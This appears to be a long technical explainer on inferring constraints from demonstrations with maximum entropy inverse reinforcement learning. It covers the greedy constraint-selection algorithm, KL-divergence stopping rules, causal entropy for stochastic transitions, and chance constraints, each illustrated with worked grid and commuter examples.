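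Another approach is to penalize larger constraint sets. Scobee and Sastry suggest subtracting a penalty for each minimal constraint in a set. On the river, forbidding the tunnel raises the log-likelihood of the five crossings by 5.47, and forbidding the ferry as well adds another 1.57. Any penalty between 1.57 and 5.47 therefore yields the sensible answer, a ban on the tunnel alone. With a penalty of 2, the method would also ban the ferry at the seventh crossing. This is not unreasonable, because with the tunnel closed, the model gives the commuter a 27% chance of taking the ferry on each crossing. A long run of bridge crossings is therefore evidence that the ferry is forbidden too.

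Liu and colleagues write the objective as the logarithm of the eliminated mass minus a penalty proportional to the constraint's size. An empty constraint eliminates no mass, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this objective can never be maximized by the empty constraint if any candidate eliminates some mass. Subtracting the penalty from the log-likelihood avoids this, because the empty constraint then has zero gain and zero penalty. Anwar and colleagues later added a penalty of this kind to the log-likelihood when they replaced the list of forbidden pairs with a neural network.

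Scobee and Sastry considered only individual minimal constraints as candidates, not combinations of them, and added one at a time until the next brought too little improvement. They did not use a size penalty, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. The 11 indicators of the six-cell grid allow 2,048 combinations, and a grid of 100 cells allows more than 10³⁰ from its states alone.

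This choice reduces the problem but does not remove its cause, because ruling out any undemonstrated state still raises the likelihood somewhat. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses the same likelihood for a mixed group of demonstrators with unknown rewards. Its candidate constraints are the single states that no demonstrator visited, and its algorithm also stops when the improvement becomes too small.

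The algorithm was tested on a 6-by-6 grid with 20 unlabelled trajectories, ten from walkers who prefer grass and ten from walkers who prefer rock. None of the walkers could enter water. The algorithm correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked several dry tiles, including one at the top right, that neither kind of walker had reason to cross.

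## Adding constraints one at a time: the greedy algorithm and its first tests (2020)

An algorithm that adds constraints one at a time must compare all remaining candidates at every step. It therefore needs each candidate's eliminated mass, the share of trajectories that set the candidate's indicator to 1 at least once. It must compute these shares without listing the trajectories.

### Counting each trajectory once

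The forward pass that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 counts a walk twice if it crosses a cell twice. Constraint inference should count it once, because one violation is enough to eliminate a walk. Because of this double counting, the expected count for M in the six-cell grid at β = 1 is higher than the share of walks that cross it. Every walk also steps right exactly twice, so the expected count for that action is 2, which cannot be a probability.

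Expected counts can also produce the wrong ranking. Bans on stepping up, on stepping down and on gravel all eliminate the same five walks, which have a total probability of 0.40. Each walk goes up once and down once, so the expected counts for these two actions are also 0.40. But the five walks take nine steps on gravel in total, so gravel's expected count is 0.73. An observer using the counts would prefer the gravel ban only because walkers who step onto gravel tend to stay there.

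Scobee and Sastry therefore make the forward pass keep a second number. The first is still D_t(s), the probability that the walker is in state s at time t. The second, Φ_t(s), is the probability that the walker is in s at time t and has already set a given indicator to 1. The difference between them is the probability of being in s with a clean record, and only this part can add to the share. If φ(s,a) is the indicator, the update is

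Φ_{t+1}(s′) = Σ [Φ_t(s) + φ(s,a)(D_t(s) − Φ_t(s))] π_t(a|s) P(s′|s,a), summed over all s and a.

Adding up Φ over all states at the deadline gives the share of trajectories that would break the constraint.

In the six-cell grid, 0.76 of the probability is on M after one step, and all of it counts because no trajectory has visited M before. After three steps, another 0.24 is on M, but a third of that belongs to S-M-B-M-G, which has already visited M, so only 0.16 is new. The share for M is therefore 0.76 + 0.16 = 0.92, whereas the ordinary count would be 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.

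The policy π_t has a time index because the walker's choices depend on how many steps remain. At S with only two steps remaining, for example, the walker always goes right. The 2008 algorithm used the same action probabilities at every time step.

One pass can update all the indicators together. In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) mention computing each candidate's partition function with a backward pass instead, which in its simplest form takes a separate run for every candidate. They also point out that an observer who knows the task in advance can compute the shares before seeing any demonstrations, and then only has to rule out the candidates that the demonstrations violate. This works for the first constraint, but each later one needs new shares because they depend on the constraints already chosen.

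The pass also gives the share at every intermediate time. Scobee and Sastry suggest that these intermediate values might make it possible to infer rules that depend on earlier steps, like the recharging robot's rule about drying off, but they did not try it.

### The greedy loop

The algorithm takes a nominal MDP, a candidate set, the demonstrations and a threshold, and then proceeds in five steps:

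1. Start with an empty constraint set.
2. Impose the current set on the nominal MDP, then run the backward pass and the modified forward pass on the result.
3. Strike out every candidate that any demonstration breaks, and pick the remaining candidate with the largest share.
4. Calculate how much closer this candidate would bring the model to the demonstrations. If the improvement does not exceed the threshold, stop and return the current set.
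5. Otherwise, add the candidate to the set and go back to step 2.

Each candidate constraint can be checked against the demonstrations separately, because a set of constraints permits a demonstration exactly when every constraint in the set permits it.

Step 2 matters because candidates overlap. In the ten-cell grid with a limit of six steps and β = 1, the direct walk has a probability of 0.35 and each of the 14 detours has a probability of 0.047. Suppose the observer has recorded only the walk along the top. That walk uses all three moves and every cell except K, L and N, so only these cells remain as candidates. Their shares are 0.86 for K, 0.81 for L and 0.86 for N, which add up to far more than 1 because most walks cross more than one of these cells.

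The algorithm has to break the tie between K and N. If it picks K, three walks remain, each with probability 1/3. Two cross N and one crosses L, so N's share is 2/3 and L's is 1/3, and the algorithm adds N. Only the recorded walk is then left, so L's share is zero and the loop stops.

The algorithm banned both K and N. K is a false positive, because a second recording in the earlier example showed that it was open. With a ban on N alone, the recorded walk would have had a probability of 1/3, which is not surprising for a single recording. The algorithm banned both cells because it kept adding bans as long as the next one improved the fit enough.

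### What the greedy bound guarantees

Choosing the best set of constraints of a given size is a form of the maximum coverage problem. In the standard problem, the goal is to choose i sets from a collection of overlapping sets so that they cover as many elements as possible. Here the elements are the feasible trajectories, each weighted by its probability under the nominal model, and each candidate constraint covers the trajectories it would forbid. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The greedy method, which repeatedly adds the set that covers the most remaining weight, is fast and has a guarantee on how close it comes to the best coverage.

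Scobee and Sastry take the guarantee from Hochbaum and Pathria (1998), who proved it for weighted elements in *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum k-coverage*. Maheshwari's lecture slides *Max k-coverage* give the short proof. Let E* be the largest mass that any i candidates can eliminate together, and E_j the mass that the greedy algorithm eliminates in its first j steps. The shortfall is E* − E_j.

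If the algorithm could add all i of the best candidates at once, they would eliminate at least the whole shortfall. So at least one of them would eliminate 1/i of it, and the greedy choice eliminates at least as much as that one. Each step therefore leaves at most (i − 1)/i of the shortfall. The shortfall starts at E*, so after i steps

E_i ≥ [1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i] E*.

The guaranteed fraction is 1 for one constraint, 0.75 for two, 0.70 for three and 0.65 for ten. It approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, as the number of constraints grows.

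Hochbaum and Pathria also cover the case where each step finds only an approximately best set. If every choice achieves at least a fraction a of the best available improvement, the total is at least 1 − 1/e^a of the maximum. So an observer who could only estimate the shares, but always chose a candidate at least 90% as good as the best one, would still eliminate at least 59% of the maximum.

These guarantees apply to the eliminated mass E, but the observer is trying to maximise the likelihood. The probability of a demonstration is proportional to 1/(1 − E), which rises steeply as E approaches 1. With two constraints and an optimum of E* = 0.99, the bound guarantees only 0.75 × 0.99 = 0.7425. The best pair leaves a mass of 0.01, while the greedy pair may leave as much as 0.2575. Each demonstration may therefore be about 26 times less likely under the greedy pair, and a set of ten demonstrations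 more than 100 trillion times less likely.

The worst case can occur, as in a town with an east bridge, a west bridge and a slow ferry, which have nominal probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Slightly more than half the trips over each bridge also use a motorway. Both bridges are closed, so every recorded trip takes the ferry. The candidate constraints are bans on the east bridge, the west bridge and the motorway.

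The motorway ban eliminates slightly more than either bridge ban, so the algorithm picks it first. It then bans one of the bridges, which brings the eliminated mass to about 0.7425. The ferry now has a probability of about 4%, whereas banning both bridges would have made it 1. Maheshwari uses the same arrangement of overlapping sets to show that the greedy method can reach only about three quarters of the best coverage.

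The algorithm can continue past two constraints. In the third round it closes the other bridge, which raises the ferry's probability to 1. The fit is now perfect, but the result still contains the false ban on the motorway, because the algorithm never removes a constraint. Hochbaum and Pathria prove that the greedy method can cover everything with a number of sets within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. So if the loop runs for long enough, a poor early choice doesn't worsen the final fit, but it does leave extra constraints. For someone who wants to reuse the constraints on a new task, these may well be worse than a poor fit.

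### When to stop

Scobee and Sastry decide when to stop by using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let P_D(ξ) be the fraction of the demonstrations that follow trajectory ξ, and P_C(ξ) its probability under the model with constraint set C. The divergence is

D(P_D ‖ P_C) = Σ P_D(ξ) log [P_D(ξ) / P_C(ξ)].

It is zero when the model matches the observed frequencies exactly, and it grows as the model gives the demonstrated trajectories less probability.

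They preferred this to a rule based on the probability of the demonstrations, because that probability shrinks with each added recording, even if the model fits every recording equally well. The divergence depends only on the frequencies, so ten recordings of a walk give the same value as one.

The rule has a simpler form. If a candidate has a share of m under the current model, adding it multiplies the probability of every demonstration by 1/(1 − m). The logarithm in the divergence therefore falls by the same amount for each demonstrated trajectory, and the reduction in the divergence is

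−log(1 − m).

With the paper's threshold of 0.1, the algorithm adds the best candidate if m is greater than 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. It forbids the candidate if no demonstration includes it and more than 9.5% of trajectories under the current model would include it. Shah and colleagues note that the rule is equivalent to requiring a minimum increase in the log-likelihood.

For the commuter who crossed the river by bridge five times, the divergence starts at 1.407. Forbidding the tunnel reduces it to 0.313, and forbidding the ferry as well reduces it to zero. The second reduction is more than three times the threshold, so the algorithm forbids the ferry too. But a commuter who was free to take the ferry would choose the bridge five times in a row 21% of the time, so the five crossings are weak evidence that the ferry was closed.

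The algorithm's result doesn't depend on the number of bridge crossings. After one crossing it forbids the ferry, although a commuter who could use the ferry would take the bridge 73% of the time. After 20 crossings it also forbids the ferry, but this is now justified because the probability of avoiding the ferry by chance is only 0.2%. The algorithm makes the opposite error when the reduction in divergence is below the threshold. If an action has a 5% chance of appearing in a trajectory under the model, the algorithm will never forbid it. Even after 100 demonstrations without the action, which would happen by chance only 0.6% of the time, the reduction is still only 0.05.

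The objection to a probability-based rule isn't convincing. The probability of the whole data set falls as demonstrations accumulate, but the stopping decision depends on how much one more constraint changes that probability. The gain in log-likelihood is N times the reduction in the divergence, where N is the number of demonstrations. It grows with N because more demonstrations are stronger evidence, and dividing by N discards the information about that strength. Stocking and colleagues later gave a formula for confidence in a single constraint that depends on the number of demonstrations.

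By the same arithmetic, the rule is fairly safe when the number of demonstrations, N, is much larger than 1/d, where d is the threshold. If the constraints found so far are the true ones and a harmless candidate's share is exactly d, the probability that all N demonstrations avoid it by chance is e^(−dN). With d = 0.1, that is 37% for ten demonstrations and about 1 in 22,000 for a hundred. Lowering d to 0.01 raises the probability for a hundred to 37%, so an observer who wants to catch rarer violations needs proportionally more demonstrations.

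Another difficulty, which more data would not solve, is that a small improvement from one constraint doesn't mean the remaining improvements will be small. The likelihood rises more and more steeply as the eliminated mass approaches 1, so later constraints can bring larger improvements than earlier ones. In the town with two bridges, the three bans reduce the divergence by 0.68, 0.67 and 3.25.

Suppose a hall has 20 equally convenient doors, each with a nominal probability of 4.95%, and one distant door with a probability of 1%. Everyone uses the distant door because the others are locked. Forbidding any one of the 20 reduces the divergence by only 0.05, so the algorithm stops at once and returns no constraints. Forbidding all 20 would raise the probability of each demonstration from 1% to 100%. The coverage bound does not help here because it applies only to the constraints the loop adds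 before it stops.

Looking for a sudden drop in the improvements is not a reliable alternative. When McPherson and colleagues ran the same loop on a simulated grid in which moves sometimes slip, the improvements fell off after the fourth constraint, but the fifth was still a true constraint. The sixth was false and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered.

### Larger candidates have an advantage

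In the hall, if the candidate set includes a single constraint that forbids all the convenient doors, the algorithm would add it immediately because it eliminates 99% of the mass. The outcome therefore depends on how the observer divides the world into candidates. Stocking and colleagues say that a larger region can "explain away" more of a demonstrator's departures from the best path, so it is likely to eliminate more mass whether or not it is really forbidden. They allow any collection of regions as candidates, including overlapping ones, but recommend making them equal in size.

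Scobee and Sastry's minimal constraints each forbid one thing, but they differ greatly in size. On a 9-by-9 grid with eight possible moves, a state constraint contains at most eight state-action pairs, while an action constraint can contain as many as 81. The likelihood puts the two on a common scale, as Scobee and Sastry intended, but a uniform prior gives a ban on one square the same probability as a ban on a whole kind of move.

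The six-cell grid shows how this can lead to an error. Suppose B is the only forbidden cell. The walker can then reach G in two ways, directly or by S-A-S-M-G, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at β = 1. Ten recordings will all show the direct walk 28% of the time. When they do, a ban on gravel eliminates a mass of 0.40 and a ban on B only 0.32, so the algorithm closes the whole top row. (The equivalent bans on stepping up and stepping down tie with the gravel ban.)

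A single recording of the walk S-A-S-M-G would correct this. The walk steps on gravel, goes up and comes down, so it rules out all three larger bans and a ban on A. That leaves only B and C, and the algorithm picks B because its share is 0.32 and C's is 0.16. Once B is closed, no walk can reach C, so the algorithm stops with the right answer.

Penalizing the number of minimal constraints would not remove the advantage, because the gravel ban and the ban on B each count as one. The penalty would have to depend on how much of the MDP each constraint covers, or the prior would have to directly assign lower probability to broad bans than to narrow ones.

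### The test on a 9-by-9 grid

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on simulated walkers in a grid of 81 cells. The walkers started in the bottom-left corner, headed for the bottom-right, and could move to any of the eight neighbouring cells. The reward was the negative of the distance travelled. Some cells produced a "green" feature and others a "blue" one. With distance as a third feature, there were 92 possible minimal constraints: 81 states, eight actions and three features.

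The true environment contained constraints of all three kinds, none of which were given to the algorithm. Scobee and Sastry drew 100 demonstrations from the maximum entropy model with the true constraints in place, and ran the algorithm with a threshold of 0.1. It selected six constraints, all of them correct, starting with a feature constraint, then an action constraint, then four state constraints.

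Scobee's dissertation also gives the model's expected shares after one, two and six constraints. The algorithm selected the broad constraints first and the single cells last, as expected given the advantage of larger candidates. That advantage did no harm in this test because the broad constraints were true.

The algorithm missed one of the true environment's constraints, a ban on diagonal moves up and to the left. The start and goal were both on the bottom row, with the goal to the right, so such a move takes the walker away from the goal both vertically and horizontally. Even a walker free to make this move would rarely do so, which makes its absence from 100 recordings weak evidence of a ban. Because the algorithm stopped without selecting the move, the predicted share of trajectories containing it must by then have been at most 9.5%. At that threshold, further recordings of the same task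 would not have revealed the ban, though a task with a goal up and to the left might have.

Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging the results over ten independent draws for each combination. They measured the false positive rate (the fraction of selected constraints that were not real) and the final divergence between the model and the demonstrations. Lower thresholds produced more false positives because the algorithm accepted constraints that improved the fit only slightly. More demonstrations reduced false positives and improved the fit.

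With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the divergence was also very low, but many of the constraints were false. The algorithm had overfitted the few demonstrations by forbidding much of what they happened to leave out, and the divergence alone would not have revealed this. Scobee and Sastry judged that a threshold of 0.1 struck a good balance, giving a reasonably low divergence and, with enough demonstrations, few false constraints.

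The test conditions favoured the algorithm. The simulated walkers followed exactly the model it assumes, with exactly the reward it was given, and the candidates included every true constraint of the kinds tested. The false positive rate also does not count missed constraints, so failing to detect the diagonal ban did not raise it. Scobee and Sastry could choose a good threshold only because they knew the true constraints. Someone with recordings of real people would have to take a threshold from elsewhere, as Scobee and Sastry did in their second test.

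### Sixteen people and an obstacle

The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers who walked across a floor from a fixed start to a fixed goal, with an obstacle in between. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot-square cells and converted each person's path into a trajectory through them. The nominal reward, learned from recordings made on the empty floor, depended on distance. They considered only state constraints, because they gave the algorithm no other features of the room and assumed people could move freely in any direction.

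With the threshold still at 0.1, the algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor but marked only some of the obstacle's cells. Once it had marked the cells that people would otherwise have crossed most often, few of the remaining trajectories reached the rest of the obstacle. The share crossing any unmarked cell was then too small to pass the threshold, so the algorithm stopped. The missing cells hardly matter for predicting where people will walk from this start to this goal, but they could matter to a robot that approached the obstacle from another side.

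The algorithm also marked three cells that the obstacle did not occupy. Scobee and Sastry note that finding the rest of the obstacle would have required a lower threshold, which might have added more false cells. A higher threshold could have removed false cells, but at the risk of missing more of the obstacle.

Scobee's dissertation examines the three false cells by comparing the recordings with predictions from two models, one with the true obstacle and one with the inferred constraints. The second model predicted more traffic to the left of the obstacle, which matched the recordings better. Scobee concludes that the algorithm was maximising the likelihood as intended, and that some effect missing from the model may have influenced how people walked.

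If so, a better search would not have removed the error, because the false constraints fit the data better than the true ones. The recordings from the empty floor could not have prevented it either, because they included no obstacle to pass, and a reward based on distance cannot represent a preference for passing on the left. The algorithm could change the model only by forbidding cells, so it may have treated a habit of passing on the left as a prohibition, just as it would treat a commuter's dislike of tunnels as a ban on using them.

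## When actions have random outcomes

In both tests, Scobee and Sastry assumed that a step always leads to the cell the walker aims for. But cars skid, and drones drift in the wind. When outcomes are random, the likelihood formula is wrong because it weights whole trajectories by their rewards, and each trajectory includes random outcomes as well as the walker's choices.

Suppose someone can take a safe option worth 0, or a gamble that pays +2 or −4 with equal chance. The gamble loses 1 on average. The trajectory model multiplies each trajectory's weight by the chance of its outcome. With β = 1, the gamble has a total weight of ½e² + ½e⁻⁴, or 3.70, against 1 for the safe option, so the model predicts that people gamble 79% of the time. Almost all of the gamble's weight comes from the winning outcome, so the model also predicts that gamblers win 99.8% of the time, as if they could choose the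 outcome, although the true chance is 50%.

Someone who chooses by average payoff, with the same β, would gamble only 27% of the time, since e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.27, and would refuse five times in a row 21% of the time with no ban in place. A ban on gambling would therefore make five refusals only 4.8 times as probable. The trajectory model gives five refusals a probability of about 1 in 2,300 without a ban, so under that model a ban would make them 2,300 times as probable. To an observer who wrongly uses the trajectory model, an expert who sensibly plays safe seems to be forbidden to gamble.

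Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their formula is exact only for deterministic transitions. They offer it as an approximation when random outcomes have little effect on the demonstrator's behaviour and on the partition function. For the general case, they point to the maximum causal entropy model.

### Counting only the entropy of the choices

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, start from the fact that someone acting in a random world learns each outcome only after choosing. The probability of an action may therefore depend on the states and actions so far, but not on later states. The causal entropy adds up the uncertainty in each choice, given what the person knows at that point:

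H(A‖S) = Σ H(A_t | S₁, …, S_t, A₁, …, A_{t−1}), summed over the time steps t.

Gleave and Toyer show that the ordinary entropy of a trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. Maximising the ordinary entropy therefore rewards unpredictable outcomes for their own sake. In the gamble, the coin flip adds log 2, or 0.69, to the entropy, which has the same effect as 0.69 of extra reward. Even a model that keeps the coin fair would then predict the gamble 42% of the time instead of 27%. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this term "bonus entropy" and notes that it can lead a learned policy towards the most random parts of an environment.

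To find the policy that maximises expected reward plus causal entropy, start with the last choice before the deadline. Let Q(s,a) be the reward for taking action a in state s. The task is to choose probabilities π(a) that add up to 1 and maximise

Σ π(a) [Q(s,a) − log π(a)].

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, makes π(a) proportional to exp Q(s,a). Substituting this back gives the maximum itself, V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a). One step earlier, the walker does not yet know which state will come next, so the value of an action includes the average of V over the possible next states. Repeating the argument back to the start gives

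Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′)],

V_t(s) = log Σ exp Q_t(s,a), summed over the actions a,

π_t(a|s) = exp(Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s)).

These are the "soft" Bellman equations. When transitions are deterministic, exp V_t(s) is the weight that the backward pass computed in the six-cell grid, and at the start state it equals Z.

With random transitions, the causal model averages V over the next states, while the trajectory model averages exp V and then takes the logarithm. Averaging exponentials gives most of the weight to the best outcome. The gamble is therefore worth −1 under the causal model and +1.31 under the trajectory model.

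*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, an earlier attempt at an exact treatment by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, has a similar recursion, but its printed version averages Z where the 2010 paper averages log Z. This is probably a misprint, because the printed version does not reduce to the ordinary backward pass when transitions are deterministic.

Ziebart and colleagues also prove that, among all predictors that see the states one at a time, the maximum causal entropy model has the smallest worst-case log loss over the behaviours that match the observed feature counts. Trajectory weighting has no such guarantee. They tested the model on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately imperfect recordings of hovering, and the learned controller hovered at least as well as the recorded flights. They compared it with a margin-based method that looks for a cost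 under which the demonstrations are optimal, so the experiment doesn't measure how much is lost by weighting trajectories.

The causal model still assumes that people care only about average reward. If the gamble paid +5 or −3, the model would predict that people accept it 73% of the time. Under the model, five refusals by a cautious person would then be about 700 times as likely with a ban as without one. McPherson and colleagues, who brought causal entropy to constraint inference in 2021, suggest that models of how people judge risk might describe human experts better.

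### What it means to forbid a state

A walker can obey a ban on a state by never choosing an action that leads there, but only if transitions are deterministic. If they are random, the walker may end up there by accident. Suppose three paths lead past a pond, which the nominal model ignores. The path along the bank is the shortest and has a nominal reward of −1, but 30% of those who take it fall in. The boardwalk is longer, with a reward of −2 and a 10% chance of falling in. The road is the longest, with a reward of −3 and no chance of falling in.

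| Path | Reward | Chance of a fall | Free walker | After discarding falls | Falls limited to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | −1 | 30% | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Boardwalk | −2 | 10% | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Road | −3 | 0% | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The last three columns give each path's probability at β = 1, with no constraint and under two interpretations of a ban on the pond.

Scobee and Sastry propose the first interpretation in an appendix. They assume that someone has kept only the demonstrations that satisfy the constraints. If an action leads to an empty state (one with no permitted actions) with probability p, a fraction p of the times people took that action will be missing from the data. The observer should therefore set the probability of reaching an empty state to zero, divide the probabilities of the other next states by 1 − p, and multiply the probability of choosing the action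 by 1 − p before rescaling the choices to add up to 1. For the bank path, this gives 0.67 × 0.7 = 0.47, which becomes 0.60 after rescaling. An action that always leads to an empty state gets probability zero, as it does when transitions are deterministic.

These adjusted probabilities describe the recordings that remain. Scobee and Sastry stress that neither the environment nor the walker has changed. The recorded walkers may not mind the pond, and the bank is still the most common path among recordings in which the walker stays dry.

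The adjustment also accounts only for the risk in the next step. Suppose a path is dry at first but later crosses a stretch where half the walkers fall in. Half of the recordings that begin on this path will be missing, yet the formula does not reduce the probability of choosing it, because the first step carries no risk. To describe the surviving recordings correctly, the formula should use the chance of staying dry until the end of the walk as its factor.

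McPherson and colleagues instead use chance constraints, which apply to the walker's decisions. For each forbidden state x there is a threshold ψ(x), and the walker may take action a in state s only if

P(x | s, a) ≤ ψ(x).

A threshold of 0 forbids any action that could lead to x, and a threshold of 1 forbids nothing. With a threshold of 10% for the pond, the walker may use the boardwalk and the road but not the bank. Bans on actions need no threshold, because the walker decides which action to take.

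The same recordings can give very different evidence under the two interpretations. Suppose five walkers all take the boardwalk and stay dry. Under the first interpretation, a ban on the pond makes these recordings 3.6 times as probable, because it explains only why no one got wet. Under the second, a chance constraint of 10% makes the choice of the boardwalk 238 times as probable, because it explains why no one took the shorter path. A recorded fall would contradict the ban but not the chance constraint, since someone who accepts a 10% risk will sometimes fall in.

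A chance constraint limits only the risk that a single step leads into a particular state, so risk can add up over a whole walk and across several forbidden states. If each of ten steps carries a 10% risk of a fall, the chance of falling at least once is 65%. An action with a 10% chance of landing in each of three forbidden cells satisfies a 10% threshold for every one of them, but it leads to a forbidden cell 30% of the time.

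### Setting the threshold from the demonstrations

An observer rarely knows how much risk the demonstrator accepts, so McPherson and colleagues estimate it along with the constraint. Lowering a threshold can only remove actions, and removing actions that nobody took never lowers the likelihood. The maximum-likelihood threshold for a state is therefore the lowest one that permits every recorded choice. This equals the largest chance of entering that state that any demonstrator accepted, which is 10% for the five walkers on the boardwalk. The estimate depends only on the choices and the known transition probabilities, so it is the same whether or not anyone fell in.

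The threshold also has a lower limit. Suppose every action in some state carries at least a 2% chance of slipping into the pond. A threshold of 1% would leave that state without permitted actions, and its value V would be the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. Any action with even a tiny chance of leading there would then have a value of minus infinity too, because Q averages over V. Where slips are common, this could spread through most of the model. McPherson and colleagues therefore find the safest action in each state from which the forbidden state x can be reached, and take the highest of the resulting risks:

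Ψ(x) = max over such states s of min over actions a of P(x | s, a).

The threshold is the larger of Ψ(x) and the largest risk in the demonstrations.

When only one state is forbidden, this limit guarantees that every state has a permitted action. Two constraints together can still leave a state with no permitted action, if the only action safe enough for one constraint is too risky for the other.

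The estimated threshold is also the strictest of many that fit equally well. In the pond example, every threshold from 10% to just below 30% permits the boardwalk and forbids the bank, so the five recordings can't distinguish between them. If a new task offered a path with a 20% risk, the estimated threshold would forbid it, although nothing in the recordings suggests the walkers would have refused it. As long as the demonstrators obey the true threshold and the lower limit does not take effect, the estimate never exceeds the true value and rises towards it as the recordings include riskier choices.

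Liu and colleagues credit this threshold rule to earlier work by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues on task specifications, but McPherson and colleagues derive it themselves from the monotonicity of the likelihood.

### Comparing all the candidates in one pass

To rank constraints, McPherson and colleagues compare the value of the start state with and without each candidate. Let V⁰ be the values under the constraints found so far and V⁺ the values after adding one more. The ratio is

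F_t(s) = exp V⁺_t(s) / exp V⁰_t(s).

Adding a constraint removes terms from the sums that define V, so F is never greater than 1. Among the candidates that permit every demonstration, the best has the lowest F at the start.

Computing V⁺ separately for every candidate would take a full backward pass each time. A short derivation avoids this. Write the constrained sum as

exp V⁺_t(s) = Σ exp(r(s,a) + E[V⁺_{t+1}(s′)]), over the actions that the new constraint permits.

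Since V⁺ = V⁰ + log F, each term equals its value in the unconstrained sum, exp Q⁰_t(s,a), times exp(E[log F_{t+1}(s′)]). Dividing by exp V⁰_t(s) turns the first factor into the current policy:

F_t(s) = Σ π⁰_t(a|s) exp(E[log F_{t+1}(s′)]), over the permitted actions.

The algorithm sets F to 1 at the deadline and works backwards. At each state it keeps one value of F for every candidate and updates them all in the same backward pass that computes V⁰. It then adds the candidate with the lowest F at the start, uses the enlarged set as the new baseline, and runs the pass again.

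With deterministic transitions, each action has only one next state, so the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and F is one minus the eliminated mass. This is no longer true with random transitions. Suppose a ferry lands at a north or a south pier with equal chance, and an unconstrained traveller who lands at the north pier takes the main road 60% of the time. A ban on that road lets through 40% of travellers at the north pier and everyone at the south pier, or 70% overall. But F at the start is exp(½ log 0.4 + ½ log 1) ≈ 0.63. F averages logarithms over the outcomes, so it is a geometric mean, which is never larger than the ordinary mean. The forward pass that Scobee and Sastry used to find the share of violating trajectories would give the wrong number here.

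For n states and m actions, McPherson and colleagues give a running time on the order of n²(n + m), the same as they give for the deterministic algorithm. The factor n + m is the number of candidates. As printed, the algorithm also loops over the time steps and the actions, so with T steps, adding each constraint takes on the order of T·m·n²(n + m) operations. By either count, doubling the number of cells in a large grid multiplies the work by about eight, unless the program uses the fact that most moves can reach only a few cells.

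### Luck in a finite sample

McPherson and colleagues write the probability of a series of choices as exp(E[R]) / exp V₀(s₀), where E[R] is the expected reward. Only the denominator depends on the constraint. Ranking candidates by F at the start is therefore the same as ranking them by likelihood under this formula, but for an actual recording the two rankings agree only on average.

Under the soft Bellman equations, each choice contributes r(s_t,a_t) + E[V_{t+1}] − V_t(s_t) to the log-likelihood. Adding up these contributions along a recording ξ gives

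log P = R(ξ) − V₀(s₀) + Σ (E[V_{t+1}] − V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})).

Each term in the last sum is the difference between the value the walker could expect after an action and the value of the state that actually followed. It averages zero over the random outcomes. If a new constraint permits the recording, it changes the log-likelihood by

−log F₀(s₀) + Σ (E[log F_{t+1}] − log F_{t+1}(s_{t+1})).

So the average gain per recording is exactly −log F at the start, whatever permitted policy the demonstrator follows. The luck terms can reverse the ranking when there are few recordings, but they become small relative to the total as the number of recordings grows.

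In the ferry example, suppose no recorded traveller takes either main road. F is 0.63 for a ban on the north road and 0.71 for a ban on the south road, so F ranks the north ban first, wherever the recorded ferries landed. But if three of ten ferries landed in the north and seven in the south, the north ban makes the observed choices about 16 times as probable, and the south ban makes them 128 times as probable. The south ban has the higher likelihood whenever at most four of the ten ferries land in the north, which happens 38% of the time. With a hundred crossings, the rankings by F and by likelihood still disagree about 10% of the time. If the only recording is of a landing in the south, F still ranks the north ban first, even though no recorded traveller landed there.

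This problem is easy to fix because the backward pass has already computed F for every state and time. The observer can add the luck terms for each recording and rank the candidates by their exact likelihood.

A second difficulty with the greedy search is that McPherson and colleagues cite Scobee and Sastry's bound on how far the greedy choice can fall short, but don't prove it for random transitions. The original proof treats the eliminated mass as a weighted count of trajectories, and 1 − F is not such a count when transitions are random.

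The bound can fail for 1 − F. Suppose the north pier has two main roads, each taken by free travellers 49.5% of the time, and a lane taken 1% of the time. The south pier has a main road and a lane, each taken 50% of the time. Recorded travellers use only the lanes. Banning one north road gives an F of 0.711 and banning the south road gives 0.707, so the algorithm bans the south road first. Banning a north road next lowers F to 0.50, but banning both north roads instead would have lowered it to 0.10. The greedy pair therefore achieves a 1 − F of 0.50 where the best pair achieves 0.90. This is 55% of the optimum, while the bound would guarantee at least 75% for two constraints. The bound fails because the second north ban is worth much more once the first is in place, and the proof for the deterministic case relies on this never happening.

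### A grid with slippery moves

McPherson and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid. The walker tried to minimise the distance travelled and could move in eight directions, or wait once it reached the goal. Each move had a 10% chance of sending the walker in one of the other seven directions at random. The walker followed the maximum causal entropy model, and every true and candidate state constraint had a threshold of 25%.

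The first three constraints greatly increased the likelihood, and by the fifth step the algorithm had recovered the constraints it could infer from the demonstrations. The remaining true constraints lay outside the area the walkers covered. The sixth constraint it chose was on the edge of that area and was false.

The test shows that the algorithm can find forbidden cells despite slips, but it is a weak test of whether the algorithm can measure risk tolerance. A walker who heads for a neighbouring cell reaches it 90% of the time, and a walker who heads elsewhere slips into it 1.4% of the time. Away from the edges of the grid, the 25% threshold therefore permits the same moves as any other threshold between those two numbers. No move carried an intermediate risk that could have distinguished a bold demonstrator from a careful one. McPherson and colleagues also fixed the threshold for the candidates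 in advance.

They also did not run the deterministic algorithm on the same data. Slips were so rare that it might have found much the same constraints, and a single data set is not enough to estimate a false-positive rate for comparison.

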